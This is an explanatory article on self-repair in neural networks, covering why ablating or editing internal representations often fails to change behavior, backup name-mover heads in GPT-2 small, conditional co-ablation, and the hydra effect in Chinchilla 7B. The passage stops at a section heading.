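# Self-repair and redundant representations: why edits to a neural network's world model can fail to change its behavior

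## Why an edit inside a network can leave behavior unchanged

Self-repair is the tendency of a trained neural network to give much the same output after a researcher removes or alters part of its internal computation. This makes it harder to study what networks represent and what they aim at, because researchers often study these by changing something inside a network and seeing whether its behavior changes.

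Suppose an agent, meaning a network that chooses actions, walks through a maze to a piece of cheese. A researcher finds the numbers inside the network that record the cheese's position and overwrites them with the numbers for a different corner, but the agent still walks to the same place. It may be heading for a corner where the cheese usually lies, without using the record at all. Or it may be aiming for the cheese, but the edit didn't affect how it chose where to go. Its behavior is the same in both cases. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes edits of this kind to a real maze agent and reports that the network contained redundant records of the cheese's location.

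An edit or removal that produces no measurable change in behavior is a null result. Its implications depend on the network's structure and on exactly what the researcher changed.

### Layers, the residual stream and attention

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. These numbers are the network's activations. The network computes new activations for each input, but its weights, which are set during training, stay the same.

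The transformer, the design behind today's language models and some game-playing networks, breaks its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or moves in a game. It keeps a running list of activations at each token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this list the residual stream. It is simply a sum: the token's starting activations plus whatever every layer so far has added. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step that one layer takes as

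$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where $z$ is the stream, $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, and $m$ is the output of its MLP, a block of neurons that works on one position at a time. Attention heads move information between positions: a head reads from the stream at one token and writes to the stream at another. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible output, and converts those into probabilities.

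This structure means an edit can fail in several ways. Overwriting the stream at one position and one layer leaves the streams at all other positions intact, and every later layer still adds to the sum. Elhage and colleagues also point out that what a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it.

Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can measure the importance of a component, such as an attention head, in two ways. Its direct effect is how much its output adds to a logit while everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is how much the logit falls when a researcher removes the component and lets later layers respond. McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was often smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a component can also disrupt later layers. This was their first sign that later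 layers were compensating.

### Removing a component and rewriting a fact

Ablation is the removal of a component's contribution. The component still has to output something, so the researcher must pick a replacement:

- zero ablation replaces the output with zeros;
- mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs;
- resample ablation replaces it with the value it took on some other input, usually repeated with several inputs because single draws are noisy.

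Zeros are easy to use but can push the network into a state that no real input produces. The other two keep the network closer to normal operation, but they delete less. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and keep what all the inputs share. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a language model completing "The Colosseum is in". Replacing its activations with those from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the information that the sentence is in English and concerns a location.

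Ablation methods also differ in strength. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts every ablation on one scale, using language models that judge statements true or false. At +1 the component keeps its normal value, at 0 it is halfway between its values on a true statement and a matching false one, and at −1 it takes the value from the opposite statement. Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on "Rome is in Italy" and 1 on "Rome is in Spain". On the true statement, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, which changes it more than swapping in its value from the false statement would. On the false statement, setting it to zero is a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal the researcher meant to remove. Mean ablation is near 0 on average but not for each pair of statements, and the dose from resample ablation depends on which input supplies the replacement value.

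To change a fact instead of deleting it, a researcher first has to find it. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a fact, such as the state of a board square, from activations. A linear probe multiplies the stream by a matrix and picks the option with the highest score, so each option corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The same direction then serves for editing. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, worked on Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's own, they computed

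$$x' = x + \alpha p$$

where $x$ is the stream, $p$ is the probe's direction for "mine" and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They did this at every layer, not just one.

### When a readable fact counts as a world model

A successful probe shows that information is present, which is a weaker finding than it sounds. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, set out criteria for saying that a network contains a "world model". Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world $W$ is a real living room. A camera, the function $\alpha$ (unrelated to the editing strength above), turns the room into input, and the early layers $f_1$ turn the input into activations. The world model $M$ is a simplified floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. The activations contain this model if some simple function $g$, typically a linear probe, recovers the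 floor plan from them:

$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

Here $\varphi_1$ maps the real room directly to the floor plan. The equation requires that going through the camera, the network and the probe gives the same plan as drawing it from the room itself. The function $g$ must be simple because a powerful enough function could compute the floor plan from the raw camera image, and its success would show nothing about the network. For the same reason, Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function finds it in the input, and "emergent" only if none finds it in the output.

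None of this requires the network to use the floor plan. The paper describes a hypothetical network whose activations have two parts, one containing a perfect world model and the other containing everything the later layers read. For a causal world model, it therefore also requires that the model's state predict some aspect of the network's output, with evidence from intervention. Its example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether the review was favorable. The network wrote negative text when that neuron was fixed at zero and positive text when it was fixed at one. Editing experiments need a causal world model, so a world model in the full sense is a representation of the environment's state that the network also uses to produce its output.

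A probe can sometimes read information from a network's activations that does not affect the network's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image-processing transformers that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the tokens covering the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations changed the answer even though probes recovered little of the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a test with sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in activation space that often represent one recognizable concept. Ablating features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output substantially more than ablating the same number of features that only the probe relied on. After years in which probing found a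 great deal of information inside networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise urge caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* about what can be concluded from its presence alone.

So the cheese experiment can fail without any self-repair, because the researcher may have edited a representation that the probe could decode but that the network didn't use to make its decision.

### Four ways to offset an edit

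Edits to representations that the network does use can fail as well. Four different mechanisms produce this, and they call for different remedies.

A *duplicate copy* is a second place that holds the same fact at the same time and also feeds the decision. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compared this to a standard example from the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so by the usual test ("would it have happened otherwise?") neither throw caused the breakage. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller added that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that causes in networks more often add up, each contributing a measurable share of the effect.

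A *backup component* has little effect until another component fails. In the bottle story, Billy's rock is the backup, because it would have broken the bottle if Suzy's had missed. A researcher may have no way to identify backups in an intact network. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same influence on the output and the same effect when ablated alone. Any score based on those measurements must be the same for both. The researcher can tell them apart only by removing the main component and measuring again.

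In *recomputation*, the network derives the original fact again from information that the edit left unchanged, so it needs no backup component. Li and colleagues describe how this can happen in Othello-GPT when a researcher edits only the last token. The earlier tokens still carry information about the actual game, and attention can bring it back in later layers. Editing one layer had some effect, and editing several had more. A maze agent that receives an image of the maze before every step computes the cheese's position anew each time, so an edit at one step does not carry over to the next.

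A *counterweight* is active before any edit. McGrath and colleagues use a very small model to distinguish it from a backup. Let the output be $y = x + f$, where $x$ is a component that normally equals the input $u$, and $f$ is a later component that responds to $x$. If $f$ is zero while $x$ is intact and supplies $u$ when $x$ is missing, then $f$ is a backup, and $y$ equals $u$ either way. If instead $f = -x$, then $f$ is a counterweight, and $y$ is zero both before and after the ablation because removing $x$ also removes $f$. Partial cancellation is more realistic. With $f = -0.6x$, the intact output is $0.4u$, so ablating $x$ lowers the output by only $0.4u$ although $x$ was contributing a full $u$. That looks like 60 percent repair, even though no component became active in response to the ablation.

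Researchers can distinguish a backup from a counterweight, which already opposes the main signal, by making an edit gradually. A backup should do nothing until the main signal gets weak enough, while a counterweight should respond in proportion from the start. Ahmad and colleagues weakened and then reversed the true-or-false signal step by step in four open language models. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded in proportion, and 52 of those were counterweights. They conclude that apparent self-repair happens when existing opposition to the signal is released. For their task this is good evidence against a sudden switch, though they concede that other smooth curves might fit as well as a straight line. The proportions may not hold elsewhere, because they tested only one task, with a one-word answer, and chose the 81 components for their links to words about truth and falsity.

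### A decision with two copies

Testing copies one at a time can miss their effect on behavior. Suppose the cheese is to the left and the agent stores this fact twice, in copy A and copy B. It goes left if either copy is set to "left", and otherwise goes right. Changing only one copy therefore leaves its behavior unchanged.

| Edit | Copy A | Copy B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | left | left | left |
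| A only | right | left | left |
| B only | left | right | left |
| Both | right | right | right |

Copies A and B together completely determine the decision, but a researcher who edits A, restores it and then edits B gets two null results and wrongly concludes that both copies are irrelevant.

The same single edits work in the opposite direction. If the cheese is on the right, both copies start at "right", and setting A alone to "left" makes the agent turn left. Heimersheim and Nanda use this asymmetry to argue that researchers should know which direction they are testing. Disrupting a component in a normal run tests whether it is necessary, while inserting its normal value into a disrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. Under an "or" rule only insertion exposes both copies, and under an "and" rule only disruption does. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*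 (2026) proves that the same asymmetry holds in an idealized model. When several carriers of a signal are each strong enough to flip a decision, inserting any one of them flips it, but ablating any one does not. Researchers rarely know the rule in advance, which is a reason to run both tests.

Measuring logits can reveal the effect of an edit that leaves behavior unchanged. Suppose there are two copies, each of which adds 2 to the logit for left when set to "left", and the logit for right stays at 1. The intact agent favors left by 3. Editing one copy cuts the margin to 1, so the agent still turns left even though that copy contributed to the decision. Editing both makes the margin −1. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the difference between logits over most other measures for this reason. The logit difference stops helping when the contributions saturate, so that one copy alone already pushes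 the logit for left to its ceiling.

B could instead be a backup that stays blank while A holds any value and switches to "left" only if A goes blank. Ablating either one alone still leaves behavior unchanged, and ablating both sends the agent right, as with duplicate copies. But overwriting A with "right" is enough to send the agent right, because A is not blank and B never switches on. So editing a component can change behavior even when ablating it does not. Real backups usually make up only part of the loss, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, so ablating the main component still has some effect.

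The obvious remedy is to edit components together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A network with 1,000 candidate components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. If the network holds three copies of a fact, editing any two leaves its behavior unchanged, just as editing one does. As a compromise, Mueller suggests building up the set greedily, one component at a time, and also activating components where they are normally inactive.

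## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers first found backup components in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how this model completes one kind of sentence, and found heads that mattered mainly after other heads had been ablated.

The task is indirect object identification. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues built such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the network's margin, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

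### The circuit

A circuit is a set of components that together perform a task. The circuit Wang and colleagues found contains 26 heads in seven classes and works in three steps. First, some heads detect that "John" has already occurred. Others then send the position of the repeated name to the end of the sentence, which makes later heads attend less to that name. Finally, name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

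To find the name movers, the researchers replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names, none repeated. The margin fell sharply for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer, counting from zero). It rose for heads 10.7 and 11.10, which are negative name movers that attend to names in the same way but lower their logits.

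A head that works against the right answer in one sentence can improve predictions in other text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". This behavior accounted for 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the network's output. In the sentence about the store, the same behavior lowers the logit for "Mary", because the name movers are predicting a word that has already appeared.

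### How ablation revealed the backups

Each class in the circuit contained several heads with similar functions, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any by ablating all three name movers at once. Replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names reduced the margin by only 5 percent.

They then repeated their search for heads with a direct effect on the logits, with the name movers removed. The largest effects now came from heads that had contributed little before. The researchers chose eight whose effect exceeded 2 percent, a threshold they describe as arbitrary, and named them backup name movers.

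Of the eight backup heads, four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the wrong name, and one attends to the second mention of "John". Heads 9.0 and 9.7 cannot be responding to the removal of name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, removing 9.6 and 9.9 cannot change the output of 9.0 and 9.7, and 10.0 is in a later layer. These two may have been counted as backup heads because the network rescales the residual stream before computing logits, so removing large contributions changes the effect of those that remain.

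The negative name movers also helped to restore the margin. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's direct contribution to the margin rose after the ablation, and 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39 percent of the total rise. They and the backups respond to the name movers in opposite ways:

| Head type | Response when name movers write "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | Response when name movers are gone |
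|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | attends to "Mary" more | lowers its logit | attends less, so lowers it less |
| Backup | attends to "Mary" less | raises its logit | attends more, so raises it more |

It is less clear what triggers the backups. When McDougall and colleagues removed only the direction in the name movers' output that directly raises the logit for "Mary", most backups barely responded, so the signal must lie largely in the rest of the output.

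Researchers also don't know why training produces backup heads. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors networks with spare capacity, but they did not test this. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, though weaker, in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for the part of self-repair that comes from negative heads, though it could still explain the backup heads.

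### How much the backups restore

Gong and colleagues returned to this circuit in 2026 with new measurements. They set heads to zero instead of to an average, and on their prompts the intact margin was 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowered it by only 0.28. They compared the damage from removing heads together with the sum of the damage from removing each one alone:

| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
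|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group looks unimportant while the other is in place. Removing both did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects, whereas for a random set of the same size, the damage matched the sum. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) also found that including terms for pairs of components improved predictions of how unseen interventions would affect GPT-2 small.

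Removing all eleven known name movers and backups left roughly half of the margin, and the network still picked the right name on 71 percent of prompts. A researcher who recorded only the chosen name would miss the drop in the margin.

Ablation reduced the name movers' direct contribution to the margin from 2.52 to zero. The contribution of the eight documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. The contribution of the other 133 heads, including the negative name movers, rose from −0.77 to 0.39, a gain of 1.16. The backups therefore account for only about half of the repair by attention heads. As a group, they were also not fully dormant before the ablation, since they already contributed 0.57.

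Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers gradually, in steps of 25%. The average extra damage from ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The rise was nearly linear, with no threshold at which the backups switched on. This fits the rival interpretation of Ahmad and colleagues, who found that seven of the ten circuit heads their intervention could reach were already acting as counterweights in the intact network.

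### Conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backups by knowing what to look for, namely heads that write the right name. Gong and colleagues wanted a method that needs no such knowledge of the answer. Their conditional co-ablation starts from a primary set $S$, here the three name movers, and looks for heads that become more important once $S$ is gone:

1. Run the intact network and record its logits, $z_0$.
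2. Ablate each candidate head $u$ alone and record the change, $\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}$.
3. Ablate all of $S$ together and record the new logits, $z_S$.
4. With $S$ still ablated, ablate each candidate as well and record the further change, $\delta z_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$.
5. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second, and rank the heads by the result.

The score is therefore

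$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change $v$ in the logits:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \text{average over prompts of } \sum_i p_i (v_i - \bar v)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the intact network gives to word $i$, and $\bar v$ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit counts as no change, because it leaves all probabilities unchanged. Changes to the logits of very unlikely words get little weight.

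Suppose a network can output only "Mary" or "John", with intact probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The formula then reduces to 0.16 times the square of the change in the margin. Take three invented heads:

| Head | Fall in margin, $S$ present | Fall in margin, $S$ removed | Size, $S$ present | Size, $S$ removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0016 | 0.16 | 0.1584 |
| Always important | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
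| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When heads are ablated in the intact network, the always-important head has the largest effect, and the backup has almost the same effect as the irrelevant head. The always-important head still has the largest effect after $S$ is removed, so only the increase in effect between the two measurements identifies the backup.

This method avoids much of the search through combinations of heads. GPT-2 small has 141 candidate heads besides the three name movers, and the method needs two ablation runs for each, plus one for $S$ alone, or 283 in total. Testing every pairing of a candidate with a name mover would take 567 runs and would still miss effects that appear only when several name movers are ablated. Gong and colleagues proved that the change in a head's effect, $\delta z_{u|S} - \delta z_u$, equals the sum of all its interactions with one, two or all three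 name movers. The method measures this sum directly but does not measure each interaction separately.

### Why measurements of the intact network can miss a backup

The second round of ablations is necessary because, as Gong and colleagues proved, a dormant backup can look just like an irrelevant component in the intact network. Their proof uses a small artificial network with a backup $b$ and an irrelevant component $n$, both with activation 1. The output is

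$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [q + (1-q)\,a_b]\,w$$

where $w$ is the contribution that the task requires, $a_b$ is the backup's activation, and $q$ is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent. The irrelevant component does not appear in the formula at all.

When the primary set is present, $q = 1$ and the bracket equals 1 for any value of $a_b$. Ablating $b$ or $n$ does not change the output, and neither does slightly changing either activation, so gradient-based methods assign zero to both.

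Without the primary set, $q = 0$ and the bracket equals $a_b$. The backup then supplies all of $w$, so ablating the backup removes $w$ from the output, while ablating $n$ still has no effect.

The proof shows that such a case can exist, but real backups may not be this well hidden. It covers only measurements of one component at a time, not those that relate a head to other heads or to particular words in the sentence. Some of these relational measurements work very well on GPT-2 small.

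### Does the method find the right heads?

Gong and colleagues tested the ranking against the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had listed. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, and is 0.5 for a random ranking.

| Ranking method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head in the intact network | 0.603 |
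| AtP*, the best intact-state attribution method | 0.665 |
| Size of effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Attribution methods estimate how important each component is, and AtP* does this using gradients. Most of the improvement over these methods comes from comparing two states of the network. When Gong and colleagues applied the same before-and-after subtraction to AtP*, it scored 0.938.

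The gap between 0.665 and 0.941 overstates how hidden these backups are. In the intact network, ranking heads by how closely their activity tracks that of the name movers scored 0.93. Ranking them by how strongly they attend to the right name scored 0.96, though this requires knowing what a name mover does. A ranking can also score high with mistakes at the top of the list, since only eight of the 141 candidates are backups. The method's top eight included four of the backups, and its top 20 included about six.

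Another concern is circularity, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list using only the intact network. It contained five heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little, and three of them were already known as backups. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, compared with 0.444 for ablating heads one at a time.

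**Wrong primary sets.** The researchers tested whether removing any three heads would disturb the network enough to expose the same backups. They searched 5,000 random sets of three and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change to the output. With these as the primary set, the score fell to about 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Smaller errors in the set lowered the score less. Using one name mover alone gave 0.94, adding one unrelated head to the full set gave 0.92, and adding four gave 0.74.

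A head could become more important after the name movers are ablated without making up for their loss. To test for this, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze the method's top eight heads at their outputs from the intact network, so those heads couldn't respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the eight documented backups and an average of 0.27, with wide variation, when they froze eight random heads. This is good evidence that the selected heads' response supports the answer, but weaker evidence that they are the right heads, because freezing the eight that AtP* ranked highest lowered the margin by 1.36, and none of those was a documented backup.

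The 0.57 is also only about half the 1.11 increase in the documented backups' direct contribution. Other components probably compensated for part of the loss when the backups could not respond, which would be further self-repair.

Wang and colleagues proposed that an explanation is complete only if the circuit on its own responds to ablations as the whole network does. Their circuit passed this test when they removed random heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the combinations that would make the circuit and the network differ most, they found some for which the two margins differed by up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original margin.

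Gong and colleagues used a narrower version of this test. They removed the name movers from the full network and from the circuit, and compared how much margin each lost. For a circuit without backups, the two losses differed by 0.47. Adding the method's top eight heads cut the difference to 0.24, lower than the 0.30 for the circuit with the documented backups. With random heads added instead, it was 0.50. Adding eight heads chosen only for the size of their effect after the removal gave the smallest difference, 0.18. Only one of those eight was a known backup, so a small difference does not guarantee that the circuit contains the right parts.

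Gong and colleagues compared the effect of removing the name movers and the method's top eight heads with the effect of removing the name movers and the documented backups. They call the match close, but the margins differed by 0.99 on average, which is large given that removing all eleven documented heads lowers the margin by only 1.30. With random sets of eight heads in place of the method's, the difference was 1.24. The method clearly beats chance here, but the heads it picks overlap with the documented backups and do not behave quite like them.

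### Other tasks and models

No other model has a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues could only test the method elsewhere indirectly. In one experiment, they used four kinds of primary set with three prompt formats each, and measured how much repair was lost when they froze each candidate head. The correlation between this loss and the head's score was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12, so the score only weakly predicts how much repair an individual head performs.

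They also tested eight other language models, from Pythia-160M to Llama 3.1 8B, on repeated sequences of random tokens. The primary set was the four strongest induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. In all eight models, removing ten more heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing ten random ones. It also did more damage than a stricter baseline, removing the next ten induction heads, in five of the eight.

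The advantage over intact-state methods mostly disappeared in this experiment. Averaged across model families, removing the heads found by conditional co-ablation did 6.70 times as much damage as removing random heads, compared with 6.86 times for AtP*. Qwen2.5-7B raised both averages considerably, with ratios above 22. The large lead on GPT-2 small may therefore depend on backups that have unusually little effect in the intact network, or on the test, where a method can score well by finding any heads that matter for the task.

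The method also requires a researcher to know the primary set beforehand. Wang and colleagues had already identified it for GPT-2 small. The procedure produces a ranking for any set, and the 16 matched sets show that neither the damage to the margin nor the change in the output distinguishes a correct choice from a wrong one. A researcher whose edit has just failed has a harder problem, because they can't tell from the failure whether the edited component was a primary one.

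## The hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported behavior similar to that of GPT-2 small's backup heads in a much larger language model that was recalling facts. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. This suggests that such behavior is not limited to one small model and one kind of sentence. They named it the hydra effect, after the monster of Greek myth that grew new heads when Hercules cut one off. They note in a footnote that the name is not quite accurate, since sometimes only one head grows in importance and the compensation is incomplete on average.

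The team set out to automate ablation studies by having a program remove components and rank them by the damage this caused. They noticed that the network's computation changed under repeated ablations, and made this change the subject of the paper.

### The model and the prompts

The model belongs to DeepMind's Chinchilla family and has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, each made up of an attention layer and an MLP layer. The prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset that *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced for testing methods that rewrite facts in language models. Each record contains a subject, a relation, the true answer and a false alternative. For the subject "Honus Wagner" and the relation "professionally plays the sport of", the true answer is "baseball". McGrath and colleagues prompted the model with only the subject and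 relation, so it had to supply the answer.

They used 1,209 prompts, some of which may not require factual recall. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) examines a CounterFact subset of the same size, probably the same subset. It estimates that about 478 prompts require remembering the specific fact, while 510 could be answered with a shallow rule, such as guessing someone's native language from their name.

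### Reading off a layer's contribution

To produce logits, the model divides the final residual stream by its overall size, $\sigma$. It then multiplies the result by a learned scaling matrix $G$ and an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum, the logits are also a sum as long as $\sigma$ stays fixed. Leaving out the starting activations, they are

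$$\pi = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{l=1}^{32}\left(a^{l} + m^{l}\right) G\,W_U$$

where $a^l$ and $m^l$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. McGrath and colleagues could therefore pass one layer's output through this last step alone and read off how much it added to any token's logit. They did this for the token with the highest logit in the intact run. They also subtracted the average over the whole vocabulary.

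This way of reading intermediate activations through the model's output vocabulary is called the logit lens. The team applied it at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. A layer's output at an earlier token adds nothing directly to that prediction.

### Ablating attention layer 18

The paper illustrates the effect by ablating attention layer 18, which added a lot to the top token's logit. The researchers used resample ablation, replacing the layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts. The results varied considerably between replacements, but on average the layer's contribution to the original top token fell to about zero.

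They then measured every layer's contribution again. Attention layer 20 added substantially more to the top token's logit than it had in the intact run, while the other attention layers barely changed. Many MLP layers had been lowering that logit and now lowered it less.

The replacement affected only the last token, so the residual streams at the earlier tokens were intact. The experiment therefore does not show whether layer 20 is a backup or whether it recomputed the answer by fetching the same information from "Honus Wagner" that layer 18 normally fetches.

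### Direct effect, total effect and compensation

McGrath and colleagues express these observations in three quantities. Let $u(a)$ be the contribution of an attention output $a$ to the top token's logit, $\tilde a$ the replacement output, and $\hat\pi$ the top token's logit after subtracting the vocabulary average. Counting a fall in the logit as positive (the paper uses the opposite sign), the direct effect and total effect of the ablated layer are

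$$\text{DE} = u(a) - u(\tilde a)$$

$$\text{TE} = \hat\pi_{\text{intact}} - \hat\pi_{\text{ablated}}$$

The compensatory effect adds up the responses of later layers, which the total effect includes and the direct effect leaves out:

$$\text{CE} = \sum_{\text{later layers}} \left(u_{\text{ablated}} - u_{\text{intact}}\right)$$

The sum includes both attention and MLP layers. If $\sigma$ does not change, then $\text{TE} = \text{DE} - \text{CE}$.

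Suppose an attention layer adds 3.0 to the logit for "baseball", but ablating it lowers that logit by only 1.0. Later layers must have restored 2.0. These invented numbers show one way it could happen:

| Source | Intact | Ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated attention layer | 3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| A later attention layer | 0.5 | 1.7 | +1.2 |
| Late MLP layers | −2.0 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| Everything else | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
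| Logit for "baseball" | 8.0 | 7.0 | −1.0 |

A program that ranks components by total effect would give the ablated layer a score of 1.0, a third of its direct contribution. The later attention layer also becomes more important once the first is ablated, so each removal changes the ranking of the remaining components. McGrath and colleagues point out that such programs still get some signal, because compensation is usually incomplete.

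### Results for every layer

The researchers then ablated each of the 64 attention and MLP layers on every prompt. Ablating early layers had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, because their output matters mainly as input to later layers. Ablating very late layers had only a direct effect, because few layers remained to respond. Compensation closely followed the direct effect only at intermediate depths.

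For each attention layer, they fitted a straight line that predicted compensation from the direct effect. The fit was best at layer 23, where the line explained 92 percent of the variance across prompts. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss later layers restored. If later layers had restored exactly a tenth of the loss on every prompt, the line would have explained all of the variance.

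The slope of the line measures how much the later layers restored. It was below 1 at every layer past layer 13, so repair was incomplete there. At the middle layers, where the responses were strongest, attention and MLP layers together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

Attention layers accounted for much more of the compensation when the ablated layer was early in the network. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers. The 92 percent figure is therefore mostly evidence of MLP layers lowering the top token's logit less, and little evidence of one attention layer replacing another.

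### Why the MLP response is the release of a brake

In the table, the late MLP layers account for 0.8 of the 2.0 that was restored. They still lower the logit for "baseball" after the ablation, but by 1.2 instead of the 2.0 before it. These layers suppress whichever token is ahead, and they suppress it less when the ablation weakens it, so they contribute to the repair without supplying the missing answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) calls this anti-erasure.

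The layer in the example adds 3.0, but the intact network was already canceling 0.8 of that, so only 2.2 was getting through. The later attention layer then replaced 1.2, which leaves the observed fall of 1.0. Describing the whole difference of 2.0 between the layer's contribution and the observed fall as replacement would overstate how much of the layer's work another component can do. The paper's 70 percent also combines both responses, so it calls for the same caution.

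If another layer has replaced the missing contribution, the network has a second route to the answer, and changing its behavior may require editing that route too. If a layer that was lowering the logit now lowers it less, there may be no second route to find. Freezing later layers at their intact outputs can't separate the two cases, since the logit would fall by the full 3.0 in both. Checking whether the compensating layer was already lowering the logit before the ablation, as the late MLP layers were, is more informative.

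Layer 20 is harder to classify because an attention layer's contribution is the sum of what its heads add, and a head that had been suppressing the top token could raise that sum by suppressing it less. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small respond this way. McGrath and colleagues measured whole layers and suggested studying individual heads next. Their evidence that a later attention layer compensates is good, but it doesn't establish that a particular head in that layer took over the function of the ablated heads.

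"The Hydra Effect" also leaves open what the braking MLP layers are for. One possibility it raises is that they recalibrate the model, correcting its confidence across a wider range of tokens. Whatever their purpose, these layers make it harder to explain neurons by the text that activates them, because a neuron in such a layer may be responding to the prediction the model has formed so far, with no consistent connection to anything in the prompt.

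### A model trained without dropout

Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout caused the backup heads in GPT-2 small, and it was the obvious explanation for such redundancy. If dropout were the whole explanation, researchers could avoid self-repair by studying models trained without dropout. Developers of large language models mostly don't use it anyway, because a model trained on its text only once has little opportunity to overfit.

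DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without dropout or related methods that disable whole layers, but the compensation still appeared. McGrath and colleagues say this disproves the dropout hypothesis. That claim is slightly too strong, because dropout might have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small. Testing this would require two models trained identically except for dropout.

The result also does not explain why the effect occurs. Nobody ablates layers in ordinary use, so the ability to withstand ablation looks like a waste of parameters. The paper conjectures that training sometimes breaks components by accident, and that this "natural dropout" would reward robustness even if it were useless afterwards. It also mentions superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, but it tests neither idea. In later work, Rushing and Nanda traced part of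 self-repair to the rescaling by $\sigma$, and Ahmad and colleagues attributed it to counterweights.

### What the output vocabulary can miss

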